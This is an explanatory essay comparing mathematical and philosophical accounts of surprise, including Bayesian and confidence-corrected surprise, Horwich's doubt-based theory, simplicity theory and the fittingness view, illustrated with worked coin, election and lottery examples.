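The objection fails mathematically for the version that puts the earlier belief first. The equation that Baldi and Modirshanechi and colleagues derived uses only the old weights and the probability that each model gave to the event, not the posterior. A system could therefore calculate how much its beliefs would change before changing them, and use the result to decide whether to do so. Brains may not work this way, so the objection may still hold for them. Learning also need not be slow. The beliefs in Itti and Baldi's program were about the colour and motion of small patches, and nothing rules out such beliefs changing well within 400 milliseconds.

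Defenders can also argue that there is more than one kind of surprise to time. Modirshanechi and colleagues class Bayesian surprise as a measure of *enlightenment*, how much an observation has taught the observer, and Shannon surprise as a measure of *puzzlement*, how hard the observation is to reconcile with what the observer thought. Faraji and colleagues use the same distinction. An early response could then reflect puzzlement and a later one enlightenment. *Surprise and novelty in the brain* (Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues, 2023) cites several experiments that found signs of more than one such quantity at once.

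### A firm belief hardly moves

The more damaging objection concerns strength. Suppose that Fay's coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, and then tails.

| Heads in a row before the first tail | Shannon surprise of the tail | Bayesian surprise, earlier belief first | Bayesian surprise, later belief first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.44 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 3.6 bits | 0.77 bits | 0.55 bits |
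| 100 | 6.7 bits | 0.83 bits | 0.60 bits |
| 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 0.83 bits | 0.61 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 0.83 bits | 0.61 bits |

Most people would surely be more astonished by a tail after a million heads than after ten. Shannon surprise at the tail keeps rising with the number of heads, but Bayesian surprise has almost stopped rising by the hundredth head, because from then on a tail has about the same effect on Fay's belief. After 1,000 heads she gives tails a probability of 1 in 1,002, and the first tail raises it to 2 in 1,003. After a million heads, the first tail again roughly doubles the probability. In both cases, she still believes that the coin nearly always lands heads.

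Stronger commitment to a belief therefore lowers Bayesian surprise whenever the event doesn't overturn the belief. Anna was surer of her coin than Ben was of his, and her Bayesian surprise at heads was less than a sixth of his. Faraji and colleagues instead designed their confidence-corrected surprise so that an unlikely event surprises the more committed person more.

Measuring the change in predictions instead of beliefs makes the problem worse. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a related measure, *postdictive surprise*, which tracks how far the observer's forecast of the next outcome moves. For the tail after 1,000 heads, it is only 0.0004 bits.

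One reply is that the tail is very puzzling but not very enlightening, and that Bayesian surprise is only meant to measure enlightenment. This is consistent, but it means Bayesian surprise does not capture the ordinary sense in which the tail is surprising. The same is true of the poor footballer's bicycle kick, which changed nobody's opinion.

A better reply is that Fay's list of possibilities was too short. She assumed she was tossing the same coin throughout, which few real people would do. Suppose the coin was briefly out of her sight before toss 1,001, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody swapped it for one whose bias could be anything. The tail now has a Shannon surprise of only 7.4 bits, because a tail would be quite likely after a swap. But its Bayesian surprise, with the earlier belief first, rises from 0.83 to 3.3 bits, because Fay becomes 83% sure that a swap took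 place. Modirshanechi and colleagues allow for such abrupt changes in their versions of both Bayesian and Shannon surprise.

On this account, the tail astonishes people because it makes them suspect that something has happened to the coin. This seems right for many surprises, including the strange car at work, but it works only if the observer already gave the right suspicion some probability. If you are walking to the office wondering only whether it will rain, a pink elephant on the path is about equally improbable either way, so it leaves your opinion about the rain unchanged and its Bayesian surprise is zero. The value is larger only if you already had hypotheses about escaped circus animals or practical jokes, which you may well have thought up only after seeing the elephant.

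Baldi warned in the 2002 paper that low surprise does not show that the observer has a good model, since the whole class of models may need "a complete overhaul". Baldi admitted that the theory did not explain how people decide that none of their models is adequate.

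## Measuring commitment: confidence-corrected surprise

In a 2016 preprint, Faraji and colleagues proposed *confidence-corrected surprise*, a measure designed to rise with commitment, unlike Bayesian surprise. They published a revised account in *Neural Computation* in 2018.

In the published version, they limit the measure to puzzlement, not enlightenment. They illustrate the distinction with a saying that most people laugh twice at a joke, once when they hear it and again when they get it. The first laugh reflects puzzlement and the second enlightenment, which can also come after hard work, as when someone finally understands an elegant proof. In their view, Shannon surprise is an incomplete measure of puzzlement because it ignores how committed the person was to their beliefs.

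### Four requirements

They set four requirements for a measure of puzzlement:

1. It depends on the observer's commitment to a belief as well as on the event's probability.
2. At the same level of commitment, it falls as the event becomes more probable.
3. For an improbable event, it rises with commitment.
4. A surprising event influences learning.

The first three requirements concern the size of the score. To meet the last, they built a learning rule on the measure. Commitment here is the negative entropy of the belief distribution. For a finite list of models, it is zero when the observer is certain of one model and negative otherwise. It is −0.57 bits for Anna and −1.58 bits for Ben.

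### Comparing a belief with a blank slate

Faraji and colleagues assume that our picture of the world is always too simple and partly wrong. Since we know this, we should be ready to revise it, and they therefore compare the observer's opinion with that of someone who has no opinion to defend. This *naive observer* knows the same models as the real one but gives them all equal weight, and then sees the new event. By Bayes' rule, the naive observer's belief becomes

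p̂(θ) = p(x|θ) / Σ p(x|θ),

where the sum runs over all the models. Confidence-corrected surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real observer's current belief and this one, with the current belief first:

S = Σ π(θ) · log₂ [π(θ) / p̂(θ)].

The formula uses the belief the observer held before the event, so it doesn't require working out what the observer will believe afterwards. Faraji and colleagues suggest that a brain could calculate this surprise quickly. If different networks of neurons stood for different models, each could respond to an event in proportion to the probability its model gave that event. The pattern of responses would then represent the naive observer's belief.

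They also show that the measure contains both of its main rivals. As Modirshanechi and colleagues write the result, in a world whose rules don't change,

confidence-corrected surprise = Shannon surprise + Bayesian surprise + commitment − A(x).

The Bayesian surprise here is the KL divergence with the earlier belief as its first argument. The last term, A(x), is the naive observer's Shannon surprise at the event plus that observer's commitment. It depends on the event and the list of models, but not on the real observer's beliefs.

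### An election with four candidates

Three colleagues are waiting to hear which of four candidates will be their next chief executive. Each colleague weighs four models, one for each candidate. Each model gives its own candidate a high probability of winning and divides the rest, the error rate, equally among the other three. Faraji et al. do not set a value for this rate. If it is 0.1, each model gives its own candidate a probability of 90% and every other candidate 3.3%.

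Colleague A is usually well informed and puts 75% on the model for candidate 1 and 25% on the model for candidate 2. Colleague C is uninformed and uninterested and puts 25% on each model. Candidate 2 wins.

A and C had both given this result a probability of 25% (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 3.3%), so its Shannon surprise is 2 bits for both. Their Bayesian surprise is also equal, because both had put 25% on the model for candidate 2 and the other three models all gave candidate 2 the same 3.3%. It therefore makes no difference how each colleague had divided the remaining 75% among those three models.

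The naive observer, on learning that candidate 2 has won, puts 90% on the model for candidate 2 and 3.3% on each of the others. The divergence from this belief is

A: 0.75 · log₂(0.75/0.033) + 0.25 · log₂(0.25/0.9) = 3.37 − 0.46 = 2.91 bits

C: 3 × 0.25 · log₂(0.25/0.033) + 0.25 · log₂(0.25/0.9) = 2.18 − 0.46 = 1.72 bits.

| When candidate 2 wins | Colleague A | Colleague C |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to this result | 25% | 25% |
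| Shannon surprise | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Bayesian surprise, earlier belief first | 1.72 bits | 1.72 bits |
| Commitment | −0.81 bits | −2 bits |
| A(x), the term for the data alone | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Confidence-corrected surprise | 2.91 bits | 1.72 bits |
| Good's index | 0.80 bits | 0 bits |

The 1.19-bit difference between A and C comes entirely from their difference in commitment. Faraji and colleagues find it counterintuitive that Shannon surprise gives A and C the same value, and most people would probably agree that A has more reason to be surprised. They also suggest that Bayesian surprise would be higher for A if both beliefs were updated. That is a mistake, because the two Bayesian surprise values are equal whatever the error rate and whichever belief comes first.

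Colleague B has heard rumours and puts 75% on the model for candidate 3 and 25% on the model for candidate 2. B is exactly as committed as A, but to a different candidate.

| Winner | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.53 bits | 4.10 bits | 1.72 bits |
| Candidate 2 | 2.91 bits | 2.91 bits | 1.72 bits |
| Candidate 3 | 4.10 bits | 0.53 bits | 1.72 bits |
| Candidate 4 | 4.10 bits | 4.10 bits | 1.72 bits |

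In this example the measure meets the requirements about probability and commitment. The more probable A and B had thought the winner was, the lower their scores. Commitment raises the score only when the result goes against the belief. When the favourite wins, A scores lower than C.

Still, Good's index, which uses only the predictions, also ranks A as more surprised than C, so the example doesn't show that a measure of surprise has to use the belief distribution. A had given candidate 1 a probability of 68%, so A was committed to an outcome as well as to a model, while C was committed to neither.

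Anna and Ben provide a cleaner test because they predict the next toss identically. When the coin lands heads, Shannon surprise and Good's index are the same for both, but confidence-corrected surprise is 1.04 bits for Anna and 0.14 bits for Ben. The measure therefore separates people by their commitment to models. It is questionable whether it should do so here, since neither has any reason to be surprised by heads.

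### Cars, goldfish and a long run of heads

Faraji and colleagues give no figures for their other examples. The scores from here on are checks calculated from their formula, using invented numbers where necessary.

Suppose again that you are 99% sure the red car's owner parks at work as usual, with a 1% chance that the owner has left or moved. Finding the green BMW then has a confidence-corrected surprise of 6.5 bits, and finding the red car has 0.5 bits. The BMW's score stays the same however fully you describe its make, colour and plate, provided these details are equally probable under both hypotheses. Its Shannon surprise rises with each detail.

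Suppose you have only one hypothesis at the mall, that all sorts of cars come and go. The naive observer has the same single hypothesis, so the divergence is zero whichever car appears.

The joke about the two goldfish in a tank is similar. The two models are the meanings of "tank", and a naive English speaker gives them equal weight. Suppose the word "goldfish" makes the listener 95% sure that the tank holds water, while the talk of guns and driving would make a naive observer 95% sure that it is a military vehicle. The listener's confidence-corrected surprise is then 3.8 bits, compared with 1.2 bits for someone who had kept both meanings equally open. Both figures are for the moment when the listener notices that something is odd, since Faraji and colleagues do not apply the measure to getting the joke. They also see Schopenhauer as a forerunner, because he wrote of an incongruity between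 what we perceive and our abstract ideas.

The measure's best result is on the case that caused most trouble for Bayesian surprise, Fay's first tail after a long run of heads.

| Heads in a row so far | Bayesian surprise of a tail | Confidence-corrected surprise of a tail | Confidence-corrected surprise of one more head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 bits | 0.44 bits | 0.44 bits |
| 10 | 0.77 bits | 5.5 bits | 1.3 bits |
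| 100 | 0.83 bits | 11.7 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.83 bits | 18.3 bits | 7.5 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.83 bits | 38.3 bits | 17.5 bits |

The score of a tail rises with the length of the run, as it should if a tail is more astonishing after a million heads than after ten. But the score of one more head rises too, reaching 17.5 bits after a million heads, even though a head is exactly what Fay expected.

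### Committed to a model, with no view of the outcome

Expected events score high because Fay has seen far more evidence than the naive observer. After a single toss, the naive observer's belief is still spread out, whereas Fay's, after a million tosses, is extremely narrow. The divergence between the two beliefs is therefore large even when the toss agrees with everything Fay believes.

The same thing happens when Fay's coin turns out to be fair and she has seen equal numbers of heads and tails. The confidence-corrected surprise of a head is then 0.87 bits after ten tosses, 2.3 after a hundred and 3.9 after a thousand. It should fall, as Bayesian surprise does, because an ordinary toss becomes less surprising as Fay sees more of them.

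Suppose that a coin's chance of landing heads is 10%, 50% or 90%. Gita is certain that the coin is fair, and Hal thinks the three chances equally likely, so both give heads a probability of one half. After either result, the naive observer gives the fair coin a probability of one third, so Gita scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, on any toss. Hal scores 0.49 bits. Yet Gita has no more reason than Hal to be surprised by either result.

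Gita is committed to a model in which the coin is fair, but that model leaves the outcome of the next toss entirely open. Faraji and colleagues started from the claim that something can be unexpected only for a person committed to a belief *about what to expect*. Their own examples hide the difference between the two kinds of commitment, because in them anyone committed to a model is also committed to an outcome. In the election, each model makes one winner almost certain, and at work, the hypothesis that the owner parks as usual all but guarantees the red car.

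Gita's score also depends on possibilities she has ruled out. If the list contained 101 coins, with biases from 0% to 100% in steps of 1%, she would score 6.7 bits on every toss, even though her belief would be the same.

Quantities that vary continuously raise the same difficulty. Suppose Gita weighs a parcel on scales whose readings scatter in a bell curve with variance s². Her belief about the true weight is also a bell curve, centred on m, and r is the variance of her belief divided by the variance of the readings. A reading of x then scores

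[(x − m)² / 2s² + ½ (r − 1 − ln r)] / ln 2 bits.

The first part grows with the error of her prediction. The second depends only on her confidence and is zero only when r is 1. If she starts with no opinion, then after 100 readings the variance of her belief is a hundredth of the variance of the data, and a reading that exactly matches her prediction scores 2.6 bits. After 10,000 readings, an exact match scores 5.9 bits.

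Faraji and colleagues avoid this in their worked task, in which an observer tracks a changing average, by assuming at the start that the two variances are equal. The second part then disappears and an exact match scores zero. But the measure becomes the squared prediction error scaled by the variance of the data, so it no longer depends on commitment.

### The indifferent colleague

Faraji and colleagues ask why C should be puzzled by the election result, since C had no strong opinion beforehand. But C scores 1.72 bits on their measure whoever wins. If the models' error rate were 1% instead of 10%, C would score 4.2 bits and A 5.4.

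C's score is above zero because the measure is zero only for someone who already believed exactly what the event alone would suggest. When candidate 2 wins, that means someone who had put 90% on the model for candidate 2 and 3.3% on each of the others. C had no such opinion and is the naive observer, for whom confidence-corrected surprise always equals Bayesian surprise. All of C's 1.72 bits therefore measure how much C has learnt, which Faraji and colleagues call enlightenment.

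Subtracting the score of the least surprising outcome could fix this, as residual information surprise does with Shannon information. C would score zero for every winner, while A would score 2.38 bits for candidate 2. Gita and Hal would score zero on every toss. Fay would score 10.8 bits for a tail after 1,000 heads and zero for another head.

However, this repair removes the commitment term that gave the measure its name. An observer's commitment is the same whatever happens next, so it cancels out in the subtraction. A would still score higher than C, but only because A's favoured model made some winners much more probable than others.

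### Improbability that every model shares

A measure of surprise should fall as an event becomes more probable, but including Shannon surprise as one of its terms does not guarantee this. Faraji and colleagues argue that their measure meets the requirement because it includes that term. However, the measure also subtracts the term for the data alone, which can cancel Shannon surprise completely.

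Suppose Anna's coin lands on its edge, which happens once in 6,000 throws whatever the coin's bias. The Shannon surprise is 12.6 bits, but the naive observer learns nothing about the bias and still gives the three kinds of coin equal weight. Anna's confidence-corrected surprise is 1.02 bits, slightly less than the 1.04 bits she scores for heads, and Ben's is zero. Their beliefs are the same as before the toss, so a difference in commitment can't explain why the rarer event scores less.

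The formula ignores any improbability on which all the models agree. This made the BMW's number plate irrelevant, as it should, but it is wrong for coins that stand on edge. A defender can add a model to Anna's list under which the edge is much more probable, such as a coin with an unusually thick rim. That would raise the score, but the reply works only if Anna had thought of thick coins beforehand. Defenders of Bayesian surprise gave the same reply about the pink elephant.

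Opinions that have nothing to do with the event can inflate the score. Suppose that at the mall you are 99% sure that the shops close at eight. The car next to you has no bearing on this, so the naive observer remains undecided about closing time. If your belief distribution includes the question, your opinion adds 0.92 bits to the score of any car. Ten independent opinions of this kind would add 9.2 bits, more than the BMW scored at work. Such opinions don't affect Bayesian surprise, because the event doesn't change them. With confidence-corrected surprise, the theorist has to decide in advance which of a person's beliefs are relevant.

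### Equal weights on what?

The naive observer gives every model equal weight, which statisticians call a *flat prior*. For a finite list, a flat prior depends on how finely we divide the possibilities, as in the example of Gita's 101 coins. For continuous quantities, it also depends on how we express them.

Fay spreads belief evenly over the probability of heads, θ. If the naive observer does the same, the first toss scores 0.44 bits whether it lands heads or tails. But one could also describe the same coins by the probability of two heads in a row, θ². A naive observer who spreads belief evenly over θ² leans towards coins that favour heads, and gives heads a probability of two thirds on the first toss.

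| Naive observer's belief is even over | Fay's score for heads | Fay's score for tails |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of one head | 0.44 bits | 0.44 bits |
| The probability of two heads in a row | 1.30 bits | 0.30 bits |

Fay's belief and the coin are the same in both rows, and only the notation differs. Commitment has the same weakness, because the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on the scale. Fay, who knows nothing about her coin, has a commitment of zero on the first scale and 0.44 bits on the second.

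Some ways of describing the coin give no answer. Statisticians often use the logarithm of its odds, which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. Equal weight over that range adds up to infinity, and the total is still infinite after a single head, so the naive observer has no proper belief to compare with Fay's.

Modirshanechi and colleagues amended the measure partly to avoid such cases. Their version starts from the belief the observer held before any observations and updates it on the new event alone. It then compares the result with what the observer believes now. If the starting belief was flat, the two versions agree. If it wasn't, the amended version, unlike the original, does not depend on the notation, because a belief that someone actually holds stays the same however it is written.

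In an unchanging world, the amended measure is also the sum of three parts. The first is the event's Shannon surprise under the current belief minus its Shannon surprise under the starting belief. The second is Bayesian surprise, and the third is the divergence of the current belief from the starting one, which Modirshanechi and colleagues call *relative confidence*. It replaces commitment and is zero when the current belief is the same as the starting one.

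They also work out both versions for worlds whose rules may suddenly change. The more often the observer thinks the rules change, the closer the amended measure comes to Bayesian surprise, and the two are equal when the observer thinks the rules change at every step. This makes sense because such an observer should discard old evidence every time.

Modirshanechi and colleagues put the two versions in a separate category of their taxonomy, for measures that explicitly account for confidence, and expect other measures to join them. They read both versions as ways of detecting that the world has changed, although they think confidence could also matter to someone who only wants accurate predictions. Their reading helps explain why a tail after 1,000 heads scores so high, since an observer who suspects a change has good reason to ask how far a long-held opinion is from what the latest event suggests.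 It doesn't explain why an ordinary toss should score higher as Fay grows surer that nothing has changed. In *Seeking the new, learning from the unexpected*, a doctoral thesis that includes the taxonomy, Modirshanechi (2024) calls the question of how to measure surprise unresolved and disputed.

The amendment does not change the scores of Fay, who started with a flat belief. Anna's score now depends on how she became confident. If she trusted the bank from the start and has never tossed the coin, her relative confidence is zero and heads scores only 0.02 bits, less than Ben's 0.14. If she began as undecided as Ben and became confident by tossing the coin many times, heads still scores 1.04 bits. We do not know how A came to put 75% on candidate 1, so A's score for candidate 2's victory could be 2.91 bits, if A began with no opinion, or 1.72, if A had favoured candidate 1 all along. In the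 second case, the well-informed A and the indifferent C have equal scores again.

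## Why twenty heads surprise us and a jumble does not

Gita, who is certain that her coin is fair, tosses it twenty times and gets twenty heads. This had a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, or a Shannon surprise of 20 bits. Lange (2008), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, points out that HTTHTHHTTTHHTHTHHTTH is exactly as likely. Yet the heads would astonish almost anyone, and the jumble almost nobody. Gita's commitment can't explain the difference, because she is committed only to a model that gives both sequences the same probability. The thirteen spades raised the same puzzle, but with coins it is easier to calculate what each proposed solution implies.

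### Doubting the coin

The philosopher Paul Horwich, in *Probability and Evidence* (1982), asked why scientists give a theory so much credit for a surprising prediction. Special relativity predicts that clocks moving near the speed of light run measurably slow, and that slow-moving clocks do not. Both predictions have come true, but only the first seems to be striking evidence for the theory. Horwich explained the difference by arguing that a surprising event must be improbable and must also make us doubt what we had assumed about the circumstances. We doubt our assumptions when some other view of the circumstances, which we had thought implausible, would have made the event highly probable.

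Unlike Gita, Ivan allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that his coin has heads on both sides, and otherwise takes it to be fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the two-headed coin.

| Heads in a row so far | Ivan's belief that the coin is fair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 49.4% |
| 15 | 3.0% |
| 20 | 0.1% |

Twenty heads therefore reduce Ivan's belief in a fair coin from 0.999 to about 0.001. The jumble has a tail on the second toss, which rules out the two-headed coin and raises his belief to 1. Horwich's account classifies both sequences correctly, but Shannon's measure does not. For Ivan, the probability of twenty heads is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 1/1,048,576, or just over 1 in 1,000.

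| | Twenty heads | The jumble |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the coin is fair | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| Ivan's averaged probability | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,050,000 |
| Shannon surprise | 10.0 bits | 20.0 bits |
| Good's index | −10.0 bits | 0.0 bits |
| Bayesian surprise, later belief first | 9.9 bits | 0.001 bits |

Shannon surprise wrongly ranks the jumble as more surprising than twenty heads, because the suspicion that the coin has two heads makes twenty heads more probable as well as more alarming. Good's index, which subtracts the entropy, rates twenty heads as far less surprising than an average sequence. Bayesian surprise is close to Horwich's idea and ranks the two sequences correctly, provided that the later belief comes first in the divergence. In the other order, the jumble's score is infinite because it rules out the two-headed coin.

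Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, separates two ideas in Horwich's account: the event lowers our confidence in the assumed circumstances, and a rival hypothesis would make the event likely. They usually go together, as they do for Ivan, but the first can hold without the second. Suppose you are 90% sure of the circumstances, and an event that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under them lowers your confidence to 50%. The rival hypothesis must then have given the event a probability of less than 1%, so it did not make the event likely. Horwich told Baras that the loss of confidence was the official account, and that the rival hypothesis was just one way of bringing it about.

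A rival hypothesis can explain our surprise only if it is probable enough beforehand, because every sequence has some rival that predicts it. A magician fond of Lange's jumble might have rigged the coin to produce it, but that is too improbable to matter. A hypothesis that guarantees a particular sequence of twenty tosses needs a prior probability of about one in a million to become as credible as the fair coin once that sequence occurs. Ivan gives the two-headed coin a prior of 1 in 1,000, about a thousand times that. But there are over a million sequences a magician might like, and if Ivan spread his 1 in 1,000 evenly over all of them, no sequence would change his belief in the fair coin.

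On this account, twenty heads are special because of what Ivan already thought about how people cheat, which makes the account fragile. Baras gives the example of a die that lands 3535353535. The sequence seems as suspicious as ten fives, but loaded dice favour one face, and no familiar trick makes a die alternate. The account therefore implies that someone who had never thought of such a trick would have no reason to doubt the die. Allowing every hypothesis that comes readily to mind, however improbable, would make the account too permissive. A demon who loves the sequence 613251436253 could then make it suspicious, even if the probability of such a demon was 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

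Baras also objects that Horwich's account may get the explanation backwards. On this objection, we doubt the die because ten fives look like no accident, so that appearance can't consist in our doubting it. The objection is weaker than it seems, since Ivan's doubt follows from Bayes' rule alone and doesn't require the run to seem striking first.

### An honest coin

The philosophers George Schlesinger and David Harker raise a more serious objection, which is that we can still be surprised when every rival hypothesis has been ruled out. In Baras's version, an oracle guarantees that a die is fair, and the die then comes up five on ten rolls in a row. We would be at least as surprised as we would be without the guarantee, and probably more. On Horwich's account, we should not be surprised at all.

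Baras defends Horwich by distinguishing surprise from the need for an explanation. If we know that the die is fair, ten fives happened by chance, and there is nothing further to explain. By contrast, after a coin has landed heads a thousand times, another head will surprise nobody, but the run needs explaining as much as ever. Baras cares about the need for explanation because philosophers build large arguments on it, such as the argument that a universe so well suited to life must have a designer or be one of many.

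Anyone who defends Horwich on *surprise* this way, however, concedes the point. They can still say that nobody is ever as certain as Gita. If you allow a 1 in 100,000 chance that the oracle is lying and the coin has two heads, then after twenty heads you should be 91% sure that it has two heads. Perhaps people carry this well-founded suspicion over to cases where a philosopher has ruled it out by stipulation.

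Smith (2017), in *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. In Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, the two characters watch a coin land heads 92 times in a row. Guildenstern grows uneasy, then reflects that each toss was as likely to be heads as tails and should surprise nobody. Smith agrees. As Baras and Na’aman set it out, the argument rests on a principle of conjunction, which holds that if two independent events are each unsurprising, it is unsurprising for both to happen. Heads on one toss is unsurprising, so 92 heads in a row are too. Ranking theory gives the same result, because each head has rank zero and the ranks sum to zero.

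Smith's claim is about whether we ought to be surprised. It applies only to someone like Gita, because the tosses are not independent for Ivan, who after ten heads gives the next head a probability of 75%. Baras and Na'aman reject the principle even for Gita. You may expect heads as much as tails on every toss and still not expect a long run of heads. Things that don't matter separately may also matter together. It didn't matter that Elizabeth Bennet went to a certain ball, or that Mr Darcy did, but it mattered a great deal that they both went to the same one.

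### Improbable kinds and failed expectations

Schlesinger himself proposed that a surprising event must belong to an improbable *kind*. This would explain Gita's surprise even if she does not doubt that the coin is fair. As Lange notes, many more sequences have ten heads and ten tails than have twenty heads. There are 184,756 sequences with ten of each, so a fair coin tossed twenty times produces one of them 17.6% of the time.

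But every sequence belongs to many kinds. The jumble is the only member of the kind "sequences that Lange wrote out in 2008", so that kind is as improbable as twenty heads. Counting heads doesn't always pick out the right kind, either. The alternating sequence HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT has ten heads and ten tails, which puts it in the most common kind, yet it would astonish Gita. Schlesinger needs a rule for which kinds count, just as Weaver's index needed a rule for grouping bridge hands.

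Harker proposed in 2012 that surprises are improbable events that go against our expectations. This is close to the idea of commitment, and it works well for the original pair. If asked beforehand, Gita would have said she expected some heads and some tails, which has a probability of 99.9998%. Twenty heads contradict that expectation, and the jumble doesn't. But the alternating sequence doesn't contradict it either. Harker could say that Gita also expected the tosses to show no pattern, but the account would then need a way to tell what a pattern is.

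Baras and Na'aman mention Tomoji Shogenji's theory as another recent attempt to explain surprise by knowledge and belief alone. Shogenji compares a forecast's actual inaccuracy with the inaccuracy one should have expected. In a raffle with equal chances, the forecast is equally inaccurate whoever wins, so no winner is surprising. Where the outcomes have an order, as with the number of heads, Shogenji uses a score that penalises a forecast more when the result is further away. On that score, Gita's forecast for twenty tosses is 7.0 times as inaccurate as she should expect if she gets twenty heads, and only 0.4 times if she gets ten. This measures how badly an expectation failed and ranks the two results correctly. However, the alternating sequence also scores 0.4, because the score depends only on the number of heads.

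### Easy to describe, hard to produce

Twenty heads and the alternating sequence are both easy to describe. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, build a theory of surprise on this. They borrow the idea of *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols. The surprise of a string x is

d(x) = −log₂ P(x) − C(x),

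where the first term is the string's Shannon surprise under the observer's current model and C(x) is the length of its shortest description, given that model. A string that looks random has no description much shorter than itself, so the two terms cancel. A pattern leaves a large difference.

A made-up code illustrates this. The first binary digit indicates whether a plain list or a repeated block follows. A plain list gives all twenty tosses. A repeated block starts with two digits for its length, from one to four tosses, followed by the block itself.

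| Sequence | Shannon surprise | Length in the made-up code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty heads | 20 bits | 4 bits | 16 bits |
| Heads and tails alternating | 20 bits | 5 bits | 15 bits |
| Lange's jumble | 20 bits | 21 bits | −1 bit |

Only 22 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences can use the shortcut, about 1 in 48,000. Simplicity therefore picks out an improbable kind of sequence, which Schlesinger needed, and it doesn't require a list of rival hypotheses. Maguire and colleagues argue that a pattern where there should be only noise is a sign that a better model exists, even if the observer can't yet think of one. They give the example of spilt rice that spells out your name. Another is the Bulgarian lottery of 2009, in which the same six numbers came up in two consecutive draws. Officials insisted that nobody could have manipulated the draw, but the authorities still set up a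 commission to investigate.

They also think their theory explains a reaction that Bayesian surprise misses. If you see a cloud shaped like a dog, you notice it at once, then decide it is a fluke and change none of your beliefs. They call the first reaction the detection of surprise and say that Bayesian surprise measures only the learning that may follow.

Jean-Louis Dessalles developed a related account, *simplicity theory*, in which an event is unexpected to the extent that it is simpler to describe than to produce. Only descriptions available to the observer count. If you had written down Lange's jumble before the tosses, you could describe it briefly as "the sequence I predicted", and it would astonish you. The same goes for a bridge hand that a player announces in advance. The theory also fits the car examples. Producing a green X3 with a 5 in its plate at the mall takes 12.5 bits,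 and describing it takes about as many, so it is not unexpected. At work, producing "not the usual car" takes 6.6 bits, but describing it takes fewer because the usual car is already on your mind.

Both theories have the weakness that they depend on the language used to describe events. Any sequence can be described as "the sequence that has just come up", which is about as short as "twenty heads". Dessalles therefore has to exclude descriptions that borrow their content from the event itself, and his theory relies heavily on this exclusion. Maguire and colleagues consider a related worry, that some ancient language might have a short word for a jumble of thirty digits. They answer with Kolmogorov's theorem that changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount. That amount matters little for very long strings, but it can easily be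 more than twenty bits, so the theorem can't settle which sequences of twenty tosses are simple.

In practice, researchers have to invent a code. Maguire and colleagues designed one for the Irish National Lottery that records the gaps between successive numbers. It needs about 31 bits for a typical draw, even though numbering all the possible draws would take only 23. By their formula, a typical draw therefore has a surprise of about −8 bits, while the numbers 1 to 6, which take 12 bits, have a surprise of 11.

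They used this code to test whether people notice patterns. They bought two randomly generated lottery tickets and mixed each with four sequences they had chosen to be more regular, such as 2, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12. Then they asked 130 students to rank the five sequences by how likely each was to be the real ticket. Guessing would have put the real ticket first 20% of the time, but 64% of the students put it first in one set and 66% in the other. The students treated regularity as a clue to where the numbers came from, and they were right to, since the researchers had picked the other sequences for their regularity. But the researchers deliberately avoided the word "surprise", so the result doesn't show that regular sequences surprise people.

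### When surprise is fitting

The discussion so far has covered both what surprises people and what should surprise them. Baras and Na'aman separate the two and offer a theory of the second. A reaction is *fitting* if its object merits it, as a dangerous bear merits fear. A good reason to have a reaction does not make it fitting. In *A Fitting Definition of Epistemic Emotions*, Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock imagine a demon who will kill you unless you are afraid of a harmless potato. You would have a good reason to fear the potato, but only fear of the demon would be fitting, because the potato is not dangerous.

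Misleading evidence can also make a reaction reasonable but not fitting. If you think you have met an acquaintance while trekking in a distant country, your surprise is reasonable. But if the person is a stranger who looks exactly like your acquaintance, your surprise is not fitting, because the event that surprised you never happened.

According to Baras and Na'aman, surprise isn't fitting either when you should have expected the event. Suppose you come home on your birthday and see your friends' bicycles parked outside your building. You ought to infer that there will be a party. If you don't, the party will surprise you, but your surprise won't be fitting. Surprise is fitting only if you didn't expect the event and were right not to. They use this condition instead of improbability because of mathematical surprises such as the sum for 1/89.

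This condition can't be sufficient, since nearly everything that happens would meet it. Baras and Na'aman remark in their abstract that the reader had no reason to expect it to be exactly 190 words long, yet its length isn't surprising. It is also unsurprising that someone wins a lottery that must have a winner, because that is to be expected. The Robinsons' win was *not* to be expected, but it doesn't surprise strangers either. Baras and Na'aman then change the story in four ways, each of which makes the win surprising.

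| What they add to the story | Why the win now matters |
|---|---|
| The Robinsons are your close friends | It affects people you care about |
| The Robinsons give the money to research that finds a COVID-19 vaccine | It is morally important |
| Nostradamus predicted that a couple of that name would win exactly $533 million | It is a reason to give up the belief that nobody can foresee such things |
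| They won on their 53rd anniversary, with the 533rd ticket they had ever bought, filled out at 5:33 p.m. | The pattern is aesthetically striking |

They draw the *significance account* from these cases, on which surprise at a fact is fitting to the extent that the fact is both fittingly unexpected and significant to the person. Twenty heads are significant to Ivan because they cast doubt on his coin, as Horwich said. They are also significant to Gita, who has no such doubt, because of their aesthetic quality. The jumble is not significant to either of them.

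An outcome's significance here depends on how it compares with the alternatives. If you hold most of the tickets in a lottery of 1,000 and win with number 822, that number was unexpected and the money matters to you. But any of your other tickets would have won you the same amount, and you should have expected one of your tickets to win. For the same reason, a restaurant that promises "Every day a new surprise!" may never surprise a customer who likes all its dishes equally.

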